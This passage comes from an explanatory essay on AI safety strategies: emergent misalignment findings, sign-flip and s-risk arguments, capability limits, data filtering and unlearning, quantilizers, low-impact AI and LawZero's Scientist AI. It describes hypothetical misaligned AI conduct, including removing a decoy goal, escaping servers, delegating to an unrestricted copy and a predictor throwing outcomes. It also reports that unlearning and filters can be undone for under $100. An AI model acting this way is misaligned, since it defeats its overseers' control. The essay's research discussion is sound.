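But later experiments don't fit the idea of a single switch from good to evil. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could predict which questions would draw harmful answers before they gave a model the bad training. Answers tended to be more harmful when the original model represented the question as closer to the training examples (the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73). Changing only the format of the training data, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half.

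Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models on thirteen sets of training data and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment differed widely in how much they deceived, discriminated or flattered. We would expect them to misbehave in more similar ways if bad training reversed one underlying set of values.

Some of the reported effects may also come from superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave a model bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. As few as 40 good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and even protect the model from the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

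SignFlip requires an AI that pursues the opposite of human values consistently and competently. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and they caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. The experiments better support a more modest worry, that a fault in training can affect behavior the developers didn't think to check. Work by Li and colleagues suggests that developers could learn to predict some of these effects.

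### Separation from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky has proposed a design rule that would remove the possibility of SignFlip, at least from early systems. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017) defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk of an outcome worse than everyone dying quickly and paperclips filling the universe. The rule is to avoid any design that could cause such an outcome after a small change. An AI that maximises V breaks the rule, because flipping one sign would make it maximise −V. It is also open to extortion, since the most effective threat against it would be to bring about the worst future under V.

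An obvious patch is to add a decoy W, so that the AI maximises

$$U = V + W$$

The decoy heavily penalizes something harmless, such as a sheet of paper with a particular string of characters on it. Suppose the worst possible torment scores −100 under V and the paper scores −1,000 under W. If the sign flips, the torment is worth 100 and the paper 1,000, so the AI covers the universe in paper.

Yudkowsky argues that this would fail because a capable AI would remove the decoy. Nobody would have a reason to make the paper if W didn't exist, so the AI's easiest way to prevent it would be to leave W out of its successor's goal. The designers could choose a decoy that would happen occasionally anyway, but then they would have to stop the AI from neglecting everything else to prevent it.

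Yudkowsky's preferred solution is never to give an early AI a full account of human values. The AI would carry out particular tasks and avoid any effects its operators had not approved. It would put death and every fate worse than death in the same category. If the sign of its goal were reversed, it might still kill everyone, but its goal would not rank torment as worse than death.

One reader objected to this proposal on the grounds that an AI forced to choose between extinction and endless torment wouldn't care which it got. Another doubted that anyone could teach an AI what people value without also teaching it what they hate, since valuing freedom from pain means preferring it to pain. Language models strengthen this second objection because their training data includes countless descriptions of torture. Designers can hardly keep an AI from acquiring that knowledge, though they may be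 able to keep it out of the AI's goals.

The rule also postpones the ambitious goal. An AI without a full account of human values couldn't decide what the best future would be, so people would have to decide for themselves or later build a system that could.

### Gloor's fail-safe approach

According to Gloor, many things must go right for a superintelligence to produce a utopia. The right people have to build it, work out how to give it values, and find a satisfactory description of those values. They may also need to solve hard problems about how it should make decisions. Gloor wants some researchers to focus instead on preventing the worst outcomes, because avoiding a set of terrible futures should be easier than reaching one particular good one.

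Researchers would therefore first solve the problems that could cause the worst near misses, so that later progress in alignment didn't lead to them. They would also compare methods of giving an AI values by how bad their failures would be. This would lower the peak of Tomasik's curve before alignment research reached it.

Gloor also proposes a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, which would take over if the main goal failed certain safety checks. People with different values would have to agree on the checks, and the backup would have to take over at the right moment. In the 2019 accident, one bug reversed both the reward and the penalty, so a backup that shared code with the main goal might also fail along with it.

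Gloor suggests harmless practice goals for developers who take few precautions. These goals would be easy to program and interesting enough to test an AI's abilities, but the outcome would be tolerable if the AI unexpectedly became superintelligent during the test.

### Why people disagree about how much near misses matter

Near misses most worry people who think preventing intense suffering matters much more than creating happiness, because they consider some outcomes worse than extinction. Tomasik illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose the future will by default contain only a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that opposes suffering can prevent at most that millionth, but if its goal is reversed, it will create all the suffering that is possible. So if the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million, trying to make an AI oppose suffering does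 more harm than good on average.

Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and hasn't decided whether its conclusion is right. The conclusion depends heavily on how much suffering the future would otherwise contain. If that were 1% of the possible suffering, the chance of a flip would have to exceed one in a hundred for the conclusion to hold.

People who care about happiness as well as suffering have more to gain from success. Suppose that, in the earlier table, a future with the right values is worth 100, a near miss −20 and an indifferent AI 0. The expected value then rises with every increase in effort, from 0 to 16, 44, 88 and finally 100. They should still worry if near misses are bad enough. If a near miss is worth −200, the first increase in effort lowers the expected value from 0 to −20.

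No moral view protects against every near miss. Someone who cared only about preventing suffering would never ask an AI to create happy minds, and so would avoid MisconfiguredMinds. But if an AI reversed that person's values, the result would be as disastrous as reversing anyone else's.

Critics can also reply that such outcomes are too unlikely to be a priority. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni accepts that the worst s-risks (risks of suffering on a cosmic scale) seem much less likely than human extinction, which matters a great deal to anyone who expects the long-term future to be good. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that people who are unsure of their values should first prevent extinction, so that later generations have the chance to work out what matters. DiGiovanni answers that futures with vast suffering tend to be ones that human values no longer guide,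 so survival alone would not preserve that chance.

People can accept DiGiovanni's case for working on near misses without settling this dispute, because few people work on the problem and almost every moral view counts enormous suffering as bad. DiGiovanni also thinks research into AI designs that make near misses less likely is one of the more robust ways to reduce the risk.

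## Can AI be made safe by limiting its abilities?

An AI that can only play chess can't take over the world, however bad its goals are. If developers don't yet know how to give AI the right goals, they could at least deny it the abilities it would need to cause a catastrophe. The hard part is doing this while keeping the AI useful.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre attributes the danger to the combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). If a system lacks one of these, people have a way to stay in charge. A system without autonomy needs someone to act on its answers, one without generality cannot work outside its own field, and people can outwit one that lacks intelligence.

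Aguirre sets a threshold for each property. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long or complex real-world tasks without much human oversight, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It has strong generality if it handles many kinds of task, including some its developers didn't train it for, and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, though a general system must do this across a broad range of tasks.

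| System | Strong autonomy? | Strong generality? | Strong intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic lawn mower | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4, a language model from 2023 | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaFold | No | No | Yes |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes, if it drives as well as an expert |
| MuZero, which teaches itself board and video games | No, since it acts only inside games | Yes | Yes |
| Leading AI agents of late 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in many fields |

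Aguirre himself uses most of the older systems as examples. Today's agents, which didn't exist when he wrote in March 2025, seem to pass all three tests. They can translate a whole codebase or search the Linux kernel for security holes, and the models behind them also do mathematics and financial analysis. They still fall short of what Aguirre calls full AGI, which would do roughly all human intellectual work at or above expert level without help. Even so, a developer who adopted his rule now would have to remove abilities from existing products, which is harder than not adding them.

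Holding one property down while raising the others is also hard, as Aguirre admits. He points out that a model must get each step right about 97% of the time to complete a 20-step task even half the time. If a better model cuts the error rate per step from 3% to 0.5%, it has an even chance of completing a task of about 138 steps. People can then leave it to work alone for much longer, even though nobody set out to make it more autonomous.

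Giving up generality therefore looks like the safest choice. A general model tends to become autonomous again once it is accurate enough, and an AI without much intelligence is less useful. Even a superb self-driving car poses almost no risk of escaping human control, because all it can do is drive. But a narrow system can still be misused, so Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive.

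### A zone between useful and dangerous

A more detailed proposal came from the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz starts from the idea that AI is most dangerous when its effects have no known limit and nobody can interrupt them. He pictures a space with one dimension for every ability an AI might have. In that space there may be a "Goldilocks Zone" of systems that are strong enough to deliver a large share of the benefits people expect from superintelligence but too weak to cause a catastrophe.

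Mateusz conjectures that people can safely get the key benefits of superintelligence from systems that stay inside this zone. He lists whether the zone exists among his open questions.

As an invented example, suppose we score AIs from 0 to 10 on chemistry and on persuasion. Great medical benefits require a chemistry score of at least 8, and a catastrophe becomes possible when the product of the two scores reaches 20. An AI with 9 for chemistry and 1 for persuasion is in the zone, since the product is only 9. But if every training method that raises chemistry to 8 also raises persuasion to at least 4, the product is at least 32 and the zone is empty. The conjecture therefore depends partly on whether developers can greatly raise some abilities without also raising the ones that would make a catastrophe possible.

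Because nobody can measure all these abilities exactly, Mateusz adds a second layer of protection. Developers should say how large a system's effects could be and how easily people could interrupt them, both inside and outside the domain where it works. A system counts as bounded if these four assessments are enough to infer that using it won't cause unacceptable damage. The less certain people are about the size of the effects, the surer they need to be that they can interrupt them. Mateusz wants tighter bounds outside the domain, where people usually have less control.

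His first example is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells or organoids (tiny lab-grown versions of organs). The safeguards he suggests fit into the grid roughly as follows.

| | How large can the effects be? | Can people interrupt them? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the laboratory | The assistant favours drugs similar to ones already tested, and tries them on simulated organs | A person or a non-AI program checks every experiment before it runs |
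| Outside the laboratory | The assistant lacks the skills to manipulate people or copy itself to other computers | A drug reaches patients only through animal and human trials, which doctors can stop |

The assistant must be able to understand the scientific literature, use search tools, turn what it reads into a set of molecules worth searching, design tests, and correct faults while the tests run. It must not be good at modelling human psychology and social dynamics, and it must not have the computer engineering skills to replicate itself or escape from its servers.

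These two lists overlap more than they seem to. An assistant that corrects faults in an automated laboratory needs to know something about computers. One that reads the literature and browses the internet will come across a lot of information about human psychology. To avoid drugs that poison patients, the assistant must also predict which molecules are poisonous. That ability is on neither list, and it would be very useful to someone who wanted to poison people. The checks on each experiment would help with this last problem, but only while the assistant stays in a laboratory that applies them.

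Mateusz also repeats a suggestion, perhaps not entirely serious, for keeping a scientist AI inside its domain. Developers would train it only on texts translated into Sumerian, and a weaker AI would translate its output into English only if it concerned medical research. If the scientist AI escaped, it would struggle to persuade anyone of anything, and any new Sumerian text on the internet would reveal the escape.

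The scheme requires people to understand the domain well enough to foresee what could go wrong. Mateusz therefore excludes automating AI alignment research, except for subtasks that people can reliably check. This is a serious loss, since some developers hope AI will work out how to control superintelligence.

### Are abilities still uneven?

In early 2025 there was good reason to think that an AI could be strong at some tasks and weak at others without anyone designing it that way. OpenAI's o1 could answer questions at the level of a PhD but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly, even after someone explained how. The company's Deep Research agent failed to add four-digit numbers. The o1 family was also slightly worse than the earlier GPT-4o at some language tasks, which suggested that gaining one ability might require sacrificing another. Mateusz noted that language models had done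 little of importance so far, and that companies had to do a lot of work to make a clever model useful.

Little of this is still true. AI has since solved an important problem, a form of Navier–Stokes. Fitting a model to a task also takes less work now. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it reported that users were handing the model their hardest coding jobs, which had previously needed close supervision. The model was better than its predecessor at coding, reading images and analysing finances, with no obvious trade-off between them.

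AI abilities remain uneven, but this only makes AI safer if the dangerous abilities are the weak ones. A model that is bad at noughts and crosses but good at breaking into computers is still dangerous. Narrow systems are the exception. AlphaFold, Mateusz's proof of concept in 2025, is still as good an example as it was then.

### Removing an ability

If the right abilities aren't already separate, developers have to separate them. In 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, brought together by Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research, listed ways to limit each of Aguirre's three properties. To limit autonomy, developers can confine an agent to a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what the agent can affect. To limit intelligence, they can use a model only as capable as the job requires, since many people ask chatbots for little more than a fact or a summary.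 To limit generality, they can make a finished model "unlearn" a dangerous subject. The contributors concluded that these methods are not always reliable or competitive in practice.

Unlearning means training a finished model further so that it performs badly on a chosen subject. The knowledge usually comes back. Someone who can download a model can fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on examples of their choice, and a few hundred steps of this typically undo even the best unlearning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, explain that the main phase of training gives a model abilities more or less indiscriminately, and that models aren't organised in a way that lets anyone remove a single ability later.

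Leaving the subject out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns). They first searched the training data for terms connected with biological threats, and their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and seemed no worse at unrelated tasks. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, over ten times as much as models with other safeguards.

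Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a useful article could stay in the training data without its dangerous sentences. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents filtered, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for using them on much larger ones.

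But a filter that this research counts as hard to beat can still be cheap to beat. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse O'Brien and colleagues' safeguard for less than $100. They also tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences and which biologists use to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral mutations and left their other predictions almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, for at most about $80 on the largest model. The filter also worked unevenly, mainly worsening predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and hardly affecting those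 about the influenza family.

These attacks matter most for models that anyone can download. If a company keeps a model on its own servers and controls any fine-tuning, its customers can't easily put the missing knowledge back.

Secure servers don't stop an agent from looking up dangerous information that a filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use such information when someone included it in the prompt or the model had a search tool. Mateusz's laboratory assistant has to search the literature to do its job, so it could find much of what had been filtered out. Filters also work better on facts than on skills. A developer can identify documents about dangerous viruses, but persuasion and planning appear in almost everything people write.

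### Useful and dangerous abilities overlap

Mateusz calls a domain high-risk if the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. He thinks such domains are common and gives medical research and safety-critical software as examples. This raises the question of how much useful ability developers would lose by removing a dangerous one.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, provide some of the best figures. Like Rathi and Radford, they tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology, the field closest to it. They filtered out medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table compares this active suppression with other methods, in models with about a billion parameters. The first three columns of numbers show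 how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at giving the right answers to test questions, so higher numbers mean more lost knowledge.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge | Fine-tuning needed to undo it (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
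| Filtering documents, with active suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 |

Every method damaged the model's knowledge of biology. By this measure, filtering documents did about 35% as much damage to biology as to medicine, and active suppression reduced this to about 14%. General knowledge suffered much less. Developers can therefore remove a subject with fairly little damage to distant subjects but more to closely related ones, and the methods are getting more precise. Undoing suppression also took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone, but this was still only 2.09 million tokens, which is about 0.01% of the model's training data, or the length of some fifteen novels.

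In computer security, the useful ability and the dangerous one can be nearly identical, because repairing a security hole and exploiting it both require finding it first. While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic tried to separate the two by experimenting with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's skill at cyberattacks, even as its general coding improved.

The finished Opus 4.7 was less skilled at cyberattacks than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a week earlier and released only to a limited group. But Opus 4.7 was less capable in general, so it is hard to tell how much the experiment contributed to the difference. Anthropic also added automatic blocks on high-risk requests and set up a programme through which security professionals could apply to use the model for legitimate work. These measures limit who can use an ability but don't remove it from the model.

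### Abilities that nobody planned

Developers can only remove abilities they expect. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that its skill at them came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks in computer security. In controlled tests, Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when the testers told it to.

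*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests instead that the model was probably the first to receive serious, explicit training in cyberattacks. If so, a cautious developer could avoid the ability by leaving out that training. But the essay presents this as a suspicion, and it contradicts the reported account of the training, so it seems more likely that the ability was unplanned. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some people consider a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, equally good on a range of security benchmarks. We would expect this if the skill comes with general progress in coding, but both companies could also have trained for it.

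GPT-2 is an older and more benign example. OpenAI trained it in 2019 on English documents, a few of which quoted some French. Rathi and Radford recall that the model learned basic French from these quotations.

Surprises like these complicate the Bounded AI proposal, because a developer needs to know the upper limit of a system's abilities in advance. Mateusz defines unbounded AI as AI that nobody can justifiably say is too weak to cause a catastrophe. A harmless model can therefore count as unbounded if people don't understand it well enough. Testing before release helps, but testers can only find abilities they think to look for. This applies mainly to general models. AlphaFold, which is trained on proteins, shows no sign of developing unrelated abilities and has no obvious way to learn them.

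### Many services instead of one agent

Narrow systems can be both capable and predictable, so perhaps a large number of them could together provide general ability. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes something close to this, called Comprehensive AI Services. Each service performs a given task with limited resources and time, then delivers the result. One service might translate documents and another might design engines. Together they could eventually cover every task that people want done, including developing new services.

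When someone needed an ability that no service had, AI development services would build a new service under human guidance. The whole collection of services would have general intelligence, without any single system needing to have it. AI could still improve very quickly, because services would automate AI research, but this wouldn't happen inside one opaque agent rewriting itself. People could build agents, like any other product, for jobs that needed them.

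Mateusz's bounded AI would ideally know little outside its domain, whereas Drexler argues that a system can safely know a great deal about the world as long as its task is narrow. A translation service, for example, translates better if it understands what the text is about. If Drexler is right, developers don't have to separate medicine from biology, and much of the overlap problem disappears. But the safety of the system then depends on whether it sticks to its task, and that depends on how it pursues goals.

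So far AI companies have mostly built general models rather than the separate services Drexler proposed. Opus 4.7 is a single product that writes software, reads images and does financial analysis, because one general model is more convenient to sell and use than many separate services. Drexler's proposal remains technically possible, but it doesn't describe the leading systems of 2026.

The proposal also leaves open whether a system built from safe parts is itself safe. For example, a language model might be general but passive and not very clever, a protein model brilliant but narrow, and a laboratory robot autonomous but simple. Each is strong in only one of Aguirre's three properties. But if the language model chooses the questions, the protein model answers them and the robot carries out the experiments, the combined system has some of all three. Mateusz argues more generally that the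 effects of ability depend on the joint system, and that a model may gain abilities when someone builds it into a larger one.

Aguirre proposes that people monitor what passes between the parts of such combinations, even where the machines could communicate more efficiently in a form that people can't read. This seems workable at a hundred messages a day, but at a million, people would need other AI systems to read them and would have to trust those systems as well.

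Drexler answers that AI systems would struggle to conspire, because collusion is fragile and people can easily disrupt it. That may be true, but harmless parts can combine into something dangerous without a conspiracy. People can already break a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, and get a model to help with each. Self-driving cars that are safe among human drivers might be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which react differently from people. Drexler concedes that AI services bring "ample risks", including help for people who want to build dangerous agents, and that researchers still need to work out how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

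A limit on abilities therefore has to apply to the whole system, and someone has to recheck it whenever the parts change. If anyone can download a model, that job falls to its users, who can connect the model to a web browser, a laboratory or another model without telling the developer.

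## Can AI be made safe by limiting how it pursues goals?

A developer who can't separate an AI's dangerous abilities from its useful ones could keep them all and change how the AI pursues its goals. A goal that only approximates what people want does the most damage when an AI pursues it to the extreme, so an AI that stopped well short of that might be safe even with a flawed goal. An AI with no goals of its own might be even safer.

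### Quantilizers

A maximiser carries out whichever plan scores highest. In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a milder alternative called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the quantilizer with the example of an AI whose job is to win money on the stock market. A maximiser would pursue that goal whether or not it caused a crash.

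A quantilizer starts with a distribution of plans that people trust, such as the trades that human professionals make. It ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of these at random, with the same relative odds as in the original distribution. If q is 0.01, the AI picks from the best 1% of human trades, so it will probably make good money and will never choose a plan that no human trader would consider.

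Throwing away the other plans makes each surviving plan 1/q times as likely as before, and no plan can gain more than that. If h(a) is the harm done by plan a, and harm is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[h]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[h]$$

Suppose a plan from the trusted distribution does 0.0001 units of harm on average, where a catastrophe counts as 1. If q is 0.01, quantilization's expected harm is at most 0.0001/0.01, or 0.01. The designers don't have to specify the harm, because the bound also covers every kind they overlooked. *When to use quantilization* explains another of Taylor's results, that quantilization achieves the highest possible expected score if no plan may become more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the trusted distribution.

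A developer can get the same bound by sampling 1/q plans and carrying out the best one, which shows roughly how much selection each value of q allows.

| q | Similar to taking the best of | Most harm to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 plan (pure imitation) | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 10 plans | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 100 plans | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 plans | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 plans | 1 (no protection) |

The bound is weak if the harm is concentrated in one plan. An average harm of 0.0001 could mean that every plan does a little harm, or that one plan in 10,000 is a catastrophe and the rest are harmless. The quantilizer never chooses the catastrophic plan if it ranks outside the top 1%, but if it ranks inside, its probability rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Fraud and market manipulation can pay very well, so harmful plans may often rank near the top.

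Risk also adds up over many choices. If each choice has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 choices is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The trusted plans would have had only about a 1% chance of causing one over the same 100 choices.

The risk can be greater if the quantilizer chooses each step of a plan separately. Suppose a disaster takes five particular steps, and a person would take each one with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. A person would take all five only once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 could take every one of them with certainty, because 1% divided by 0.01 is 100%. If it chose the whole five-step plan at once, the chance would be at most one in 100 million. Designers should therefore apply the method to whole plans, but this requires a trusted distribution of whole plans, which is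 hard to find for a project that nobody has attempted.

This also limits what a quantilizer can achieve. If only one human research plan in a trillion would lead to a cure for some disease, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a trillion to have a good chance of finding such a plan. The bound on harm then becomes a trillion times the human average. A quantilizer is much better suited to doing familiar work well than to making the discoveries that people want from a superintelligence.

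*Explained simply quantilizers* describes the idea as still theoretical, but developers of language models often do nearly the same thing when they generate many answers and keep the one that a scoring system rates highest. The guarantee is then relative to the model's ordinary answers, so it offers little protection if those are already dangerous.

### Low impact and limited tasks

Stuart Armstrong, who has written widely on controlling AI, suggested limiting an AI's effects directly. A low-impact AI tries to do its job while leaving the rest of the world much as it would have been. In a simple version, the AI chooses the plan with the highest value of

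$$U(a)-\lambda\,I(a)$$

where U measures how well plan a does the job, I measures its impact, and λ sets how strictly the AI must avoid impact. Suppose a cautious plan has a U of 10 and an impact of 2, while a drastic one has a U of 12 and an impact of 50. If λ is 0.01, the AI prefers the drastic plan, by 11.5 to 9.98. If λ is 0.1, it prefers the cautious plan, by 9.8 to 7. If λ is above 5, it does nothing. Designers could start with a very large λ and lower it until the AI did something useful.

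Penalizing an AI's impact works only if drastic plans get high impact scores, and impact is hard to define. If it means any physical difference, turning on a fan has an enormous impact because it changes the weather some months later, so every plan looks about equally bad. If designers count only certain things, such as deaths, prices and temperatures, the AI is free to damage whatever they left out.

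Penalizing an AI for its impact also penalizes the result its designers want. Curing cancer would let millions of people live longer, so an AI built to cure it could reduce its penalty by making the patients die of something else when the cancer would have killed them. Designers could exempt the cure from the penalty, but they would also have to decide whether to exempt each of its consequences, such as a larger population and higher pension costs.

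Designers who limit an AI's impact must also decide what to measure that impact against. If they use the world as it was on the day the AI started work, the AI has a reason to stop people from changing anything. The AI has a reason to cancel out its own good effects if they instead use a world where it did nothing.

Yudkowsky's plan for an early AI, which he calls task-directed AI, uses low impact as one of several restrictions. The operators assign one limited job at a time, and the AI does it with no more power than it needs. A limited job is one the AI can finish with a bounded amount of effort, so "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't qualify.

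An AI with a limited goal can still put unlimited effort into achieving it. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, a 2015 essay, gives the example of an AI that has to collect 10,080 paperclips. If it tries to be as certain as possible of success, it might make huge numbers of spares and build elaborate sensors in case it has miscounted. The essay's solution is to have the AI look for a plan with a 90% chance of success and use as little computing time as possible to find it. The AI then has no reason to improve the plan further.

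One reader asked why a plan that is quick to find should be safe, since dangerous plans might be the quickest to find. The reply was that a less powerful mind could have found the same plan, and we don't expect such minds to take over the world. This is only partly reassuring, because even a mind with little intelligence could think of stealing the paperclips. The essay also acknowledges that the AI might save time by handing the job to a copy of itself without the restriction.

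To judge whether a plan would succeed, the essay relies on a second AI with unlimited computing power, which is supposed to be safe because it only makes predictions. Several readers doubted this. One argued that the best way to predict accurately would be to take over the world and use all its computers. Another asked how anyone could tell that a program was not an agent.

### An AI that only predicts

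Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is now trying to answer these objections. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build a system called Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means to affect the world). They want to make the system as intelligent as possible while limiting the other two. Unlike a narrow AI, it could know about every subject.

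The core of the system is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

Ordinary language models learn to continue human writing, so they also learn to imitate people who lie, want power or fear death. The Predictor's training data would present measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of computer programs as facts, and everything else as a claim made by a particular source. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The data would record only that the society made the claim in 2025. The Predictor would have to treat the truth of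 the claim as one possible explanation for why the society made it.

Training then pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining starting assumptions with all the data. The starting assumptions favour simple explanations of how the world works. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest, even if it is wrong, when its answers depend only on the assumptions and the data, and not on the effects those answers would have.

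### Predictions that ignore their own consequences

A system whose goal is to predict correctly has an incentive to make its predictions come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then throws the game.

Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this through a property of training they call consequence-invariance. Training may not reward or punish the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Developers also may not compare several versions in use and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, because that could favour a version that influences events. They can include the outcomes in the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

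The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers if asked. A footballer can likewise estimate how his team-mates would react to a prediction of defeat without wanting them to lose. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor disinterested because training gives it no stake in the outcome.

Their formal definition involves shuffling possible futures. Let σ be any shuffle that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if

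$$\Pr(A\to B)=\Pr(\sigma A\to\sigma B)$$

where A and B are any two versions of the Predictor, Pr(A → B) is the probability that a training step turns A into B, and σA and σB are the same versions with the futures shuffled. In other words, training would go the same way if equally likely futures changed places, so it can't be favouring one of them.

Symmetry rules out many hidden goals but not all, as one of their examples shows. A marker moves left or right along a line, and the Predictor's published forecasts affect which way it goes. If the Predictor treats left and right symmetrically, it can't steer the marker to +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it equally towards −5. But it could steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image.

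### The guardrail and the safety theorem

An honest answer can help someone cause harm, so a separate program checks each answer before releasing it. In LawZero's hypothetical example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance, which is not yet shown to the user. The program then uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a listed harm is if the user gets this answer, and how likely it is otherwise. The Predictor estimates a 30% chance that releasing the answer would cause harm, so the program withholds it.

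This guardrail is only as good as the Predictor's estimates of harm. A Predictor with a hidden goal could defeat it by calling dangerous answers safe. Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous Predictor as one that, even behind the guardrail, raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. Their theorem bounds the probability that training produces one:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

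To find R, we would group randomly initialised Predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, work out what share of each group is dangerous, and take the largest share. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

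The mathematics is simple, but showing that R and C are small is hard. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and severely harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

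They offer this number as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small only because it treats the errors as independent. If a single blind spot, such as a failure to notice harm that builds up slowly, caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be close to 1%. Emergent misalignment, in which a narrow fault in training changes a language model's answers to many unrelated questions, gives some reason to worry about this. The Predictor's training would be very different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

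The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariance. If training never rewards the Predictor for its effects on the world, it doesn't directly select for dangerous Predictors, though it could still favour them by accident. Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

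Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler argument that doesn't need C. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior, which has no hidden goal. The argument still assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if it used the posterior's estimates of harm. The posterior might miss a danger because the data contain too little about it. The Predictor would then be honest and meet the theorem's definition of harmless, but its estimate of the danger would be wrong.

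Several other assumptions remain untested. Nobody has written the complete procedure for sorting facts from claims. The Predictor must learn to judge whether statements are true in fields where the data consist almost entirely of claims. It might also have knowledge that it can't express in language. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie, and that this is enough for safety.

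### Agents built around the Predictor

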